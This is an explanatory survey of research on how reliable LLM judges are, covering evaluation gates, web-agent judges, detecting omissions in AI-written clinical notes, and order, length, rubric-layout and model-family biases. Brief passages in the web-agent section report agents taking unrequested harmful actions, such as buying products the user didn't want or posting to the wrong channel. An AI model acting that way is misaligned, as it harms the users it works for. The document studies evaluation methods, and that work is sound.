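A developer who knows how often a judge errs can usually correct its overall score. That was impossible with Lumivate's gate, which would have passed all 100 rounds whether the agent served every customer perfectly or politely got every order wrong. Its 100% pass rate fits any defect rate, so it cannot be used to estimate the true one. The 95% interval for 0 flags in 100 rounds goes up to 3.7%, but that is an upper limit on the gate's flag rate, not on the agent's error rate.

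If a gate can detect faults, a batch with no flags is evidence about how often they occur. Suppose a gate catches 20% of bad rounds, and 23 rounds in a batch of 100 are bad. The chance that it flags none of them is 0.8²³, or about 0.6%, so a batch without flags would be good evidence that the agent's rate of bad rounds is below 23%. The lack of flags rules out an estimate of the true rate only if the gate cannot detect the faults, as here, or if nobody knows how well it detects them. Zhang and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that a gate that raises no flags allows no estimate.

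For gates that do flag some rounds, they calculate that the true defect rate could be three to six times the reported rate. They present this as an illustration because it assumes a false-alarm rate and treats the share of problem types caught as the share of bad turns caught.

### Judges of web agents

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on a larger scale and without a gate in between. It compared the verdicts of 12 judges with experts' labels for 1,302 runs by agents that use websites. Even for the best judge, only 69.8% of the runs it passed had really succeeded, though that figure depends partly on how often the agents failed.

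Some of the mistakes resemble those at Lumivate. One agent was told to buy cereal but only put the box in its cart, and the judge wrote that it had purchased the cereal. Judges also struggled to identify side effects, such as an agent buying products the user didn't want. When a GPT-4o mini judge reported a side effect, it was right only about 7% of the time. The benchmarks' own fixed rules were more reliable than the judges when they passed a run (83.8% of the runs they passed had succeeded), but they passed only 55.9% of the successful runs. One rule rejected a correct answer because the agent had written a full sentence instead of just the name of a national park.

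The same kind of judge seems to do better with newer models. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, adapted the AgentRewardBench judge to 931 runs by agents that operate phones. Its accuracy ranged from 82.8% to 89.3%, depending on the model. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

Longer tasks are still difficult to judge. For *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had people record themselves doing pairs of similar computer tasks, then swapped the instructions. This produced runs that look complete but do not do what the user asked. On the harder tasks, the best judge was GPT-5.5 with tools for searching the recording. It was too strict, rejecting 90.0% of the mismatched runs but accepting only 71.8% of the correct ones. Across the whole benchmark, the main judges had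 the most trouble identifying runs that achieved the goal but also did something harmful that the user hadn't requested, such as posting a message to the wrong channel.

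## Clinical notes and the facts they leave out

Some errors are hard to find because they are omissions. In three published audits of AI scribes, programs that turn a recorded medical consultation into a clinical note, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether an LLM judge that reads both the transcript and the note can catch them.

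Fox is a physician at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, and the paper recommends a design by its own authors. The test notes, prompts and judgments are public, so others can check the results.

### Pairs of notes with one difference

The test set has 500 pairs of notes from 117 consultations, all of them acted, simulated or invented. One note in each pair is clean and the other has a single planted error. In 298 pairs the researchers removed a fact, such as a drug allergy. In the other 202 they added a false statement or altered a true one. They tested judges on 495 of the pairs, including 293 omissions, and on the 112 clean notes used in those pairs.

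The paired score is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the flawed note a lower score than the clean version, with ties counting as half. One judge scored the flawed note lower in 27% of the omission pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63%. Its paired score was therefore 0.27 + 0.63/2, or 0.585. A judge that guesses, or gives every note the same score, gets 0.5.

A hospital has no error-free version of a note to compare it with, so the paired score shows only how much a judge's scores respond to the error. The researchers also measured how often each judge flagged single notes. A judge's false-alarm rate is the share of error-free notes it flags, or 100% minus its approval rate for correct work.

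The main judge was GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, a cheap setup rather than the best one available. The researchers varied three choices, which gave eight designs. The prompt asked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether anything important was missing. The judge answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. And they ran it once or eight times, combining the eight answers. Four of the designs show the range:

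| What the judge checks | Answer | Runs | Paired score, added or altered content | Paired score, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

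Across all eight designs, paired scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. No design was useful on single notes. The design that caught 42.3% of the omissions also flagged almost a third of the clean notes, which gives it a Youden's J of only 0.10.

The comparison is flawed because the pairs with added or altered content came from an earlier version of the test set, while most of the omission pairs were new. This probably doesn't explain the gap, which grew slightly when the researchers counted only the new omission pairs. The best design also scored 0.83 on errors that physicians had labelled in a separate collection. Gemini 3.1 Pro, running two of the eight designs, scored 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. It was more useful on single notes, where one call caught 19.9% of omissions with a false-alarm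 rate of 2.1%. But Gemini's reasoning can't be turned off completely, so the improvement may come from the reasoning rather than the model.

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in judges of chatbot answers to patients' questions. The paper measured how often a judge ranked a complete answer above an incomplete one, where 0.5 is again chance. Three models with several kinds of rubric scored 0.49 to 0.56 on answers that clinicians had checked for omissions. On a second dataset, which GPT-4.1 had labelled using clinicians' criteria, the best judge scored 0.66.

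Judges often reached the correct verdict for the wrong reason. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only about a quarter of the time. One case would count as a success if only the verdicts were compared, but the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could drop on a pregnant woman's abdomen, while the judge wanted a warning about pre-eclampsia.

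### Why missing facts are hard to notice

Fox and colleagues think a missing fact is hard to catch because it leaves no text to check. A judge that reads "allergic to penicillin" in a note can look for the allergy in the transcript, but nothing prompts it to look if the note omits the allergy.

They take the idea partly from *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025). It gave 14 models a poem, a number sequence or a set of code changes, along with a copy that had about a tenth of its lines or numbers deleted, and asked them to list what was missing. A short program could do this perfectly, but the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71%, and no model got above 40% on the code changes. When the researchers instead inserted stray lines into poems and code, three of the models found them with an F1 of 99.5% in the poems and at least 86% in the code.

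Fu and colleagues suspect that these models miss deleted lines because of attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate each piece of its input to other pieces. A deleted line leaves nothing in the copy for attention to act on. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's F1 rose from 67% to 83%, and GPT-4.1 mini's from 36% to 52%. The result fits their explanation but is weak evidence for it, since markers would also help a person comparing two long poems. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do much better.

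Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, suggest that missing entries in a list are harder to catch because a reviewer has to think of them first, whereas a wrong entry only has to be judged. This explanation doesn't depend on attention. In their test, models reviewed answer keys with planted errors. Net of false alarms on correct keys, the models caught 30% of the wrongly included entries but only 9% of the missing ones, and the 9% was not clearly above zero.

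A judge also has to decide whether a gap matters. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) reports that judges passed 78% to 99% of worked solutions from which the researchers had deleted a required step. But the prompt asked only whether the answer followed, so passing a solution was defensible if a reader could infer the missing step. Clinical notes also leave things out for good reasons. In DeLucia and colleagues' study, judges had trouble both noticing gaps and deciding whether they mattered. Clinicians considered the gap unimportant in 50% to 81% of the false alarms, and the judge failed to notice the gap in 49% to 77% of the misses.

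People may not share this bias. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught roughly a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether these were omissions or false statements. That was a different task, and Fox and colleagues did not test human reviewers on the notes in their own study.

### Rewording, voting and prompt optimisation

Asking the judge to check for completeness and asking it for a score instead of a yes or no each raised its paired score on omissions by about 0.05 on average. Running the judge eight times added about 0.04. Together these changes raised the paired score from 0.500 to 0.634, but on single notes they mostly made the judge stricter or more lenient. For example, with a yes-or-no answer, the completeness question raised both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate by 23 to 33 percentage points.

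The prompt that Composo uses in its own product includes the instruction "Omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that instruction lowered the share of omissions caught from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an explicit instruction to report important omissions did help, raising the share to 25.6% with false alarms unchanged at 12.1%. Allowing the judge to report omissions was evidently not enough, and it had to be told to look for them. Even then, it missed about three-quarters of them, and its paired score was only 0.556.

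The researchers also used GEPA, a method that has a second model rewrite the judge's prompt based on its mistakes and keeps the versions that score better. In the main experiment, they chose prompts using 20 consultations and then tested the best ones on 47 others. The best new prompt for a judge of whole notes gained 7.3 points in paired score on the first group and 0.4 on the second. The second gain is far too small to distinguish from chance, because repeated runs of the old prompt varied by about 6 points either way. A prompt for checking individual facts gained 5.2 points on the first group but lost 2.3 on the second. Both prompts would have looked like improvements if tested only on the first group.

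However, the judge could not reason before answering in any of these searches. The winning prompt from an earlier search required it to list the important facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one, which is hard to do without reasoning. That prompt had a paired score of 0.546 on the held-out notes. When the researchers later turned reasoning on and kept the same wording, the score rose to 0.669. The search had found a useful prompt, but testing it without reasoning hid its value. The negative result for prompt optimisation therefore applies only to judges that answer without reasoning.

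### Listing the facts and checking each one

If a judge struggles to think of what is missing, another model can supply the candidates. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that does this in five steps:

1. Claude Opus 5 reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the medically important facts. It found about 39 per consultation.
2. GPT-5.5 removes duplicates, unsupported facts and details that a note would not normally include, which leaves about 38. It grades each remaining fact as critical, supporting or peripheral.
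3. GPT-5.4 reads the note and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent.
4. GPT-5.5 looks again for the facts marked absent. It can overrule a verdict only by quoting the words in the note that contain the fact.
5. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

The fourth step overturned 26% of the "absent" verdicts but did not measurably change how well the pipeline separated flawed notes from clean ones.

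The last step matters a great deal, because if the verdicts are simply averaged into a coverage score, one missing fact among 38 barely changes the result. Average coverage was 95.3% for clean notes and 92.9% for notes with omissions. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, the coverage score caught 7.6% of the omissions in the held-out notes, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same verdicts. The researchers thought of this rule after seeing the held-out results, but it did slightly better on the notes they had not used to devise it.

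The second method is the prompt from the earlier search, with reasoning switched on. The judge lists and checks the facts within a single call and returns a score, and any score below 10 counts as a flag. Both methods beat the best of the eight original designs:

| Method | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged | Paired score, added or altered content | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
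| Best of the eight designs | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.939 | $0.04 |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 0.661 | $0.45 |
| Single call with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | 0.978 | $0.05 |

The single call appears to be better value than the pipeline, though the table slightly overstates its advantage. The table lists the price of one call, but the detection and false-alarm rates come from a majority vote over three calls, which would cost about $0.14. A single run caught 39% to 41% of the omissions, with false-alarm rates between 6.2% and 9.8%. The pipeline costs less per note when several notes cover the same consultation, because its first two steps run only once. With about four notes per consultation, it costs $0.14 per note.

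The pipeline's flags are more useful to a doctor because each gives the missing fact, its severity and the transcript passage that supports it, whereas the single call's rule uses only a score below 10. But the single call checks for both omissions and invented or altered content, while the pipeline checks only for omissions and needs a second judge for the rest.

Both methods still miss most omissions, about 75 of every 100 for the pipeline and 63 for the single call. If 15 of 100 notes lacked an important fact, the pipeline would flag about four of them, along with two clean notes, and pass the other 94. About 12% of the notes it passed would still have an omission, compared with 15% before any checking. The pipeline's J is 0.22, almost the same as that of the lenient example judge in the first section, which caught a quarter of the errors. Both methods caught a larger share of critical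 omissions, 40% for the pipeline and 59% for the single call.

The pipeline caught none of the 57 omissions where the note stated the missing fact somewhere else, and the single call caught four. Fox and colleagues count these as omissions because the surviving mention is usually under a different heading, where a doctor who checks only the expected section would not see it, though a reader could reasonably say that such a note isn't missing anything. Leaving these cases out raises the detection rates to 31% for the pipeline and 44% for the single call, so both methods still miss most of the remaining omissions.

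### Whether the list is what helps

Parts of the pipeline were tested separately on the held-out notes. A plain judge that scored the whole note had a paired score of 0.570 on omissions. Adding the list of facts raised this to 0.634, adding a reasoning budget instead raised it to 0.670, and adding both raised it to 0.699. A simpler pipeline, which gave a separate verdict on each fact but skipped the severity grades, scored 0.786 without any reasoning in the checking step. The separate verdicts seem to help more than the list.

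The evidence is weaker for the single call. With the same reasoning budget, the judge scored 0.670 with the plain prompt and 0.669 with the prompt that told it to list the facts. With the listing prompt, the judge gave nearly all clean notes a perfect 10, which made it easy to set a threshold. Fox and colleagues did not test whether the plain prompt would do the same, so the reasoning alone may account for the improvement.

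Another objection is that the pipeline resembles the method that produced the test, since both start by having Claude Opus 5 list the facts in a transcript. The best answer is a cruder version that used different prompts and had GPT-5.4 write the list. It scored 0.801 on the same notes, so the advantage doesn't depend on using the same model for both jobs. But the cruder version was useless in practice. It listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged a note if any were missing, so it flagged 98.7% of the clean notes.

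Fox also read ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight designs gave different results. Without knowing which result came from which, Fox agreed with the pipeline every time. This is encouraging, but ten notes is a small sample and Fox had designed the pipeline.

### Notes from commercial scribes

The rates changed sharply on notes from real scribes. *One note in three* (2026), a census by the same group, collected 565 notes that three commercial scribes wrote from 142 consultations. A panel of models checked 5,898 suspected errors and confirmed 618. Fox and colleagues ran their judges on 87 notes with a confirmed omission and 174 in which the census had found nothing wrong.

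The pipeline caught 51.7% of the notes with omissions but also flagged 22.4% of the supposedly clean ones. The single call caught 85.1% of the notes with omissions and flagged 44.2% of the supposedly clean ones. Real notes omit more facts than the test notes do, so there is more to flag. Some of the flags on supposedly clean notes are probably correct, because the panel applied a strict standard and the census may have missed other omissions.

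A threshold set on artificial notes therefore can't be used unchanged on real ones. With its threshold lowered from 10 to 8, the single call caught 32.2% of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. The researchers chose that threshold using the same notes they measured it on, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

The pipeline often named the right facts. It flagged 45 notes with confirmed omissions, and in 34 of them a flag matched the panel's finding. The researchers matched flags to findings by shared words, which is only a rough check.

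### Errors in the clinicians' notes

To plant an omission, the researchers first needed notes that contained all the important facts. Two public collections, PriMock57 and ACI-Bench, pair consultations with clinicians' notes. The standard way to grade an AI scribe is to compare its notes with the clinicians' notes. Fox and colleagues had a language model check 98 of the clinicians' notes against their transcripts. All 98 had at least one material discrepancy, one that could change how a reader understands the patient or what care follows.

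The figure of 100% means little by itself, because a strict enough checker will find something wrong with almost any note. The checker was a single model, no clinician reviewed its full list, and the PriMock57 notes are deliberately brief. The number of material discrepancies is more informative, averaging 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench. Even if half were spurious, an average of more than three per note would remain. Most of the discrepancies were missing facts, but some notes also contained errors or presented a doctor's guess as a firm diagnosis. In one case, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite finding.

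The researchers therefore built their answer key from the transcripts. A model listed the facts in each transcript, with a supporting quotation for each. Models then ran three more checks, looking for unsupported facts, trivial or missing ones, and information that could not have come from the transcript. The researchers allowed one revision of any list with serious problems and dropped the list if the problems remained. They then had a model correct the clinician's note to match the list, and used the result as the clean note. Of the 98 corrected notes, 17 still failed the strictest check.

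A model can also leave facts out of such a list. Chen and colleagues found that models were much worse at writing a full set of correct answers than at judging answers one at a time. In a deployed system with 43,227 scored items, model-written answer keys appeared to have about ten times as many omissions as wrong inclusions, based on a model judge's assessments.

Fox and colleagues tested this risk on consultations they had invented, for which they already had lists of the facts. The model recovered 646 of 650 facts and found 13 important ones that the human lists had left out. But invented dialogue is easier to work with than a real recording. On the PriMock57 recordings, the model's lists for a third of the consultations were unusable under the first version of the instructions, partly because the model turned garbled speech into definite facts.

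Removing a fact completely was also hard. About a third of the facts in the clean notes appeared in more than one place. When the researchers tried to delete every mention of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed a later check, often because a trace remained or the note no longer read naturally. They discarded those pairs.

### Agreeing on which omissions matter

The pipeline flags a note only if it leaves out a critical fact, so its results depend on how the models grade severity. Without written criteria, two models grading the same 171 items agreed barely more than chance would predict (kappa 0.18). One of them rated 52 items as supporting, and the other rated 37 of those as critical.

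The researchers then wrote a rubric with definitions, examples and questions, such as whether the error could change what the next doctor does. Using it, two models reached a kappa of 0.66 on 683 items. The rubric doesn't account for the whole increase, because the second test also used different models and more items. In a comparison closer to the original one, kappa was between 0.50 and 0.56, still a large improvement.

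Agreement doesn't show that the grades are right. The rubric also made the models more severe. One model rated 64% of items as critical with the rubric and 51% without it. Fox graded ten facts that had led the pipeline to flag notes, without seeing the pipeline's grades, and called only one critical. After reading the model's reasons, Fox accepted six as critical and considered the other four worth recording. A clinician outside the study matched the rubric's grade on 9 of 12 errors from the census and was one grade away on the other three. The rubric therefore makes grading fairly consistent, but a hospital would still have to decide how serious an omission must be to trigger a flag.

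### Human references as truth

Suppose a scribe writes a perfect note, and a matcher compares it with a typical clinician's note from PriMock57. By the audit's count, the clinician's note omits about six material facts and gets about five others wrong, for example by overstating a diagnosis. The perfect note would lose precision for including the six facts, as happens with any incomplete reference list. It would also lose recall for not repeating the five mistakes, so a scribe that made the same mistakes as the clinician would score higher.

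Errors in the reference also distort measurements of the judge. If a judge correctly reports a missing fact but the reference lists nothing as missing, the report counts as a false alarm. This nearly happened in Fox and colleagues' own test. The pipeline flagged one of the corrected notes for omitting the patient's age, which was 74. The note did omit it, but the researchers counted the flag as a false alarm because Fox did not consider the age critical.

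Asking more clinicians may not settle such cases. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians agreed only weakly about whether an automated judge's flags were genuine. Human labels are still necessary, because a key made by models may miss the same things as the models it is used to test. Nobody outside the research team has yet checked whether clinicians would call the omissions in this test set failures, and Fox and colleagues name this as the main open question about their results.

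Anyone who grades against a human reference should first check a sample of it against the source. Each entry should include a supporting quotation or calculation, so that a reviewer can check which is right when the agent and the reference disagree.

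## Audits of order, length and model-family bias

An LLM judge's verdict can also depend on features unrelated to whether a finding is true, such as the order of the answers, their length or which model wrote them. Researchers can measure most of these biases without knowing the right answer, by changing only one such feature at a time and counting how often the verdict changes.

### Order and length

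To test for order bias, a researcher shows the judge two answers, then swaps them and asks again. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge picks a different answer after the swap. To test for length bias, the researcher adds empty text to an answer. For example, the researcher could take an agent's finding about resolution times in the incident table and add "These patterns deserve careful attention in a wider operational context." That sentence makes no claim, so it should earn no credit. Comparing naturally long and short answers would be a worse test, because the longer answers may contain more correct findings.

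Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, ran both tests on eight judges using LLMBar, a deliberately tricky set of 419 answer pairs. Four judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other four were successive releases of MiniMax's M2. The smallest Qwen model flipped on 32.0% of pairs. The MiniMax models flipped on 11.7% to 14.7%, and the newest release, M2.7, had the highest rate among them.

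The padding effect, which measures how strongly a fixed, generic string added to an answer sways the judge, was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. It is most likely a rate, like the flip rate, and if so, padding swayed the smallest Qwen model on about 55% of pairs and the MiniMax models on about 13%. Some of the 55% may be instability, since a judge that reverses its verdict on a third of order swaps will probably also reverse it about as often after any small edit.

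Across the eight judges, the more accurate ones flipped less often (a correlation of −0.957 between accuracy and flip rate). This is partly arithmetic, because a judge that flips must be wrong in one of the two orders. A judge with a flip rate of 14.7% and no other mistakes would be right only about 93% of the time.

Yang and colleagues compared each judge model with the next one up on four datasets, and only the step from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B brought a gain in accuracy that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7%. On PandaLM, a broader set of pairs, the 32B model was no better than the 1.7B one (76.9% and 77.9%). A developer who replaces a judge therefore has to test the new one on the kind of work it will grade.

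Older open models can be much less steady. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, used Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 as judges, and found an average flip rate of 55.4%. Gemma flipped on 78.8% of pairs. Indecision alone can't explain such figures. Suppose a judge picks one of the answers with probability p, wherever it appears. The chance that two independent choices differ is

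2p(1 − p)

which is never more than 50%. A higher flip rate means that position itself is affecting the choice. These judges picked the first answer in 77.8% of trials. A pair without a flip adds one vote for first place and one for second, so nearly all the flips must have come from judges that picked the first answer both times.

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdict changes. This removes the advantage of coming first, but here it would turn more than half the pairs into ties.

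### Reversed and reordered rubrics

Even when a judge scores one answer at a time, the layout of the rubric can still affect its scores. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed a five-point rubric so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. They kept the descriptions the same and converted the results back by subtracting each score from 6. A judge that follows the descriptions should get the same score either way.

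Judges also disagree with themselves when nothing has changed, even on settings meant to remove randomness. The researchers therefore ran the original rubric twice and calculated

scale effect = agreement between the two original runs − agreement between the original and reversed runs

On one set of summaries, Gemma 4 31B gave the same score in 80.8% of cases after the scale was reversed, and GPT-5.4 did so in 81.9%. Without the reversal, Gemma had repeated 97.7% of its own scores and GPT-5.4 86.2%. Reversing the scale therefore lowered agreement by about 17 percentage points for Gemma and 4 for GPT-5.4, whose disagreement was mostly ordinary inconsistency.

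Kim and colleagues tested seven judges on five benchmarks, and the effect exceeded two points in 30 of the 35 judge-benchmark combinations. A larger model was not reliably better, as Qwen3.5 122B showed larger effects than the 27B version on four of the five benchmarks. They suggest scoring in both directions and averaging the results, which doubles the number of calls.

Smaller changes to the prompt also affect scores. Li, Dou and colleagues (*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) listed the score descriptions from 5 down to 1, or in random order, without changing what any score meant. This altered 19% to 28% of GPT-4o's scores, and the average change across all answers was about a quarter of a point. Replacing the numbers with letters or Roman numerals altered 16% to 23% of scores. These figures include the judge's ordinary inconsistency, so the effect of the layout is somewhat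 smaller. Adding an example answer with a score of 5 altered about 45% of scores, but this also gives the judge new information, so the new scores may be more accurate.

### Judges from the writer's model family

A judge may favour answers from its own model family, a group of related models from one developer. To test for this bias, researchers have the same answers graded by a judge from the same family as the model that wrote them and by several judges from other families. They vary the judge because they can't change which model wrote an answer without changing the answer itself.

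In Awuni and colleagues' study, models from four families answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own answers, because a different model in its family wrote that family's answers. A family's support from a judge is the share of comparisons it won, with ties and verdicts that flipped with the order each counting as half a win.

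| Writer's family | Support from its own family's judge | Support from the three outside judges | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

Comparing how different judges treat the same family's answers removes differences in answer quality, and on this measure Qwen and Yi show the same preference for their own families. Comparing how one judge treats its own family and the others leaves those differences in. Qwen's judge gave Qwen 62.0% and the other families 46.0% on average, a gap of 16 points, while Yi's judge gave Yi 49.7% and the others 50.1%. This makes Yi's judge look fair, but according to the panel as a whole, Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

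The corrected measure can still mislead when a judge flips its verdicts very often. A judge that flipped on every pair would give every family 50%. Outside judges gave Gemma's answers 45.9%, so such a judge would appear to favour Gemma by about 4 points despite having no preference. Gemma's judge flipped on 78.8% of pairs, so this effect may account for part of its measured 8.4-point preference for Gemma. The effect can't explain the result for Qwen, because Qwen's judge gave Qwen's answers well over 50%.

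The preference also remained when the researchers accounted for human verdicts on 248 of the comparisons. However, those verdicts were noisy, with a kappa of 0.48 between the two annotators.

Familiarity is a likely cause of judges' preference for their own model family. Each judge assigned about twice as much probability per token (a word or piece of a word) to answers from its own family as to answers from other families. Controlling for this difference shrank the family effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove that familiarity causes it. The average preference of 6.7 points is large enough to matter, since it exceeds eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking in which the typical gap is about one point.

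### Judges that check answers against a source

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, found almost no such effect when judges looked for factual errors. They took questions with source passages and had a model plant one false claim in the passages. In one case, a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games became a 35% rise. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered the questions from the altered passages and often repeated the false claim. The same three models then checked every answer against the original passages, without being told about the changes.

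The main analysis used 275 questions. On each answer that contained the false claim, the researchers compared the writer's own model with the average of the other two judges. The writer's own model caught 0.5 percentage points fewer errors, with a 95% interval from 2.7 fewer to 1.7 more. The share of planted errors that each judge caught was:

| Judge | In GPT-5.4's answers | In Grok 4.3's answers | In Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers |
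|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.1% | 81.6% | 83.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 77.8% | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4% | 85.0% | 90.6% |

After adjusting for how many errors each judge catches in general, all three judges differ from the others by less than one point when grading their own answers. Without that adjustment, Gemini looks about 6 points stricter on its own answers than the other judges are, and GPT-5.4 looks about 4 points more lenient on its own. Gemini caught more errors in every model's answers, not only its own.

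One result points the other way, because the writer's own model raised 4.3 points fewer flags than the other judges did on answers that avoided the planted claim. Selvam and Ghosh had people review 25 of the flags on such answers. None was a clear false alarm, and most identified some other error. They conclude that their labels, which recorded only the planted claim, were too narrow. That seems right, but if the extra flags from outside judges were mostly correct, the writer's own model was missing real errors in its own work. The 25 reviewed flags are too few to settle this.

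The two studies can both be right because they used different tasks. Choosing between two decent answers is partly a matter of taste, and familiar wording can influence a close decision. It has much less effect on whether a judge notices that an answer gives 35% where the passage gives 48%. The studies also used different models. Awuni and colleagues used compressed versions of open models from 2024, while Selvam and Ghosh used commercial models from 2026.

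The planted errors also came from the altered passages, so the writer would not have made them by itself. A judge with the same gaps in knowledge as the writer could still catch all of them, because it is given the correct figure. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these judges don't treat their own model's planted errors leniently, but it can't show whether they share that model's gaps in knowledge. An outside judge is still safer when the material doesn't contain the answer, or when the judge has to rate how insightful an analysis is.

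### One judge with a specific rubric

Two comparisons suggest that a single judge can work well with clear criteria. In tests on school essays, biology answers, records of agents ordering DNA and responses to harmful requests, Dev and colleagues found that one whole rubric beat four setups that were more elaborate. In two of those setups, software or another model rewrote the prompt, which often added noise or fitted the prompt too closely to artificial examples. Asking about each item on a list separately sometimes helped small models but brought no consistent gain.

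The reduction in scoring error of 9 to 25 percentage points is relative to baseline graders that used the same single rubric on weaker models, such as GPT-4.1 nano and the specialised grading model Prometheus. Much of the reduction therefore reflects a better model, and the evidence for the simple design is that the other four setups gained less. The study's best models were from the GPT-4.1 generation, without extended reasoning. The study supports keeping the prompt simple, but it didn't test a panel, so it provides little evidence about whether a second judge would help.

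*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) left the judge even less room for personal preference. Experts in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting wrote 15 to 60 criteria for each of 80 tasks. One criterion, for example, required a report to mention a particular financial risk. The experts then marked whether reports by o3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1 met each criterion. A judge saw one report and one criterion at a time and answered yes or no.

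To measure bias between providers, the researchers took the share of criteria that the judge marked as met and subtracted the experts' share, separately for each writer. The bias index is the largest of the three differences minus the smallest:

| Judge | o3 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok 4 | Bias index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | +2.3 | +2.5 | +2.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | +5.5 | +4.6 | +5.0 | 0.9 |
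| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.1 | +2.8 | +2.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | −14.5 | −2.1 | −0.7 | 13.8 |

GPT-4.1 scored all three writers about 5 points too high, which barely affects their ranking. GPT-4.1 nano, one of the weakest judges, was heavily biased against o3, a model from the same developer, so weak judges can be biased without favouring their own model family.

A judge with a low index can still get individual verdicts wrong, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can offset each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed most with the experts, with an average F1 of 79.2% over the "yes" and "no" verdicts. The judges graded half of the data, about 1,200 criteria per writer, so chance alone could produce an index of a point or two, which makes the order of the best judges unreliable.

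More reasoning often increased the bias. The index for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 0.6 at low effort to 3.0 at high effort. The bias towards o3 generally grew, so Wang and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning strengthens a judge's preference for answers like its own.

Writing more evidently did little by itself to raise scores on these fixed criteria. When the researchers set GPT-5 to write more, its reports grew by 32% and its score rose by 1.1 points. Reports by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were almost six times as long as o3's but scored 15 points lower. The extra text in these reports was not empty padding.

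### Judging research proposals

Even a capable model may judge work badly when there are no clear criteria for it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

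Before the discussions, an expert's preference between two proposals matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept 92 pairs on which one researcher was highly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time.

The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others were all within the range of chance. If all 19 had guessed independently, there would be about an even chance that at least one would reach 60%. Fable's result is probably not pure luck, though, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it used more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when the model scored each proposal by itself.

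Order bias appeared here as well. Swapping the two proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and the models with the largest shifts tended to perform worst. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite a rubric instruction not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs, on the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a question.

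A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough time. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with fairly quick expert opinions. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research.

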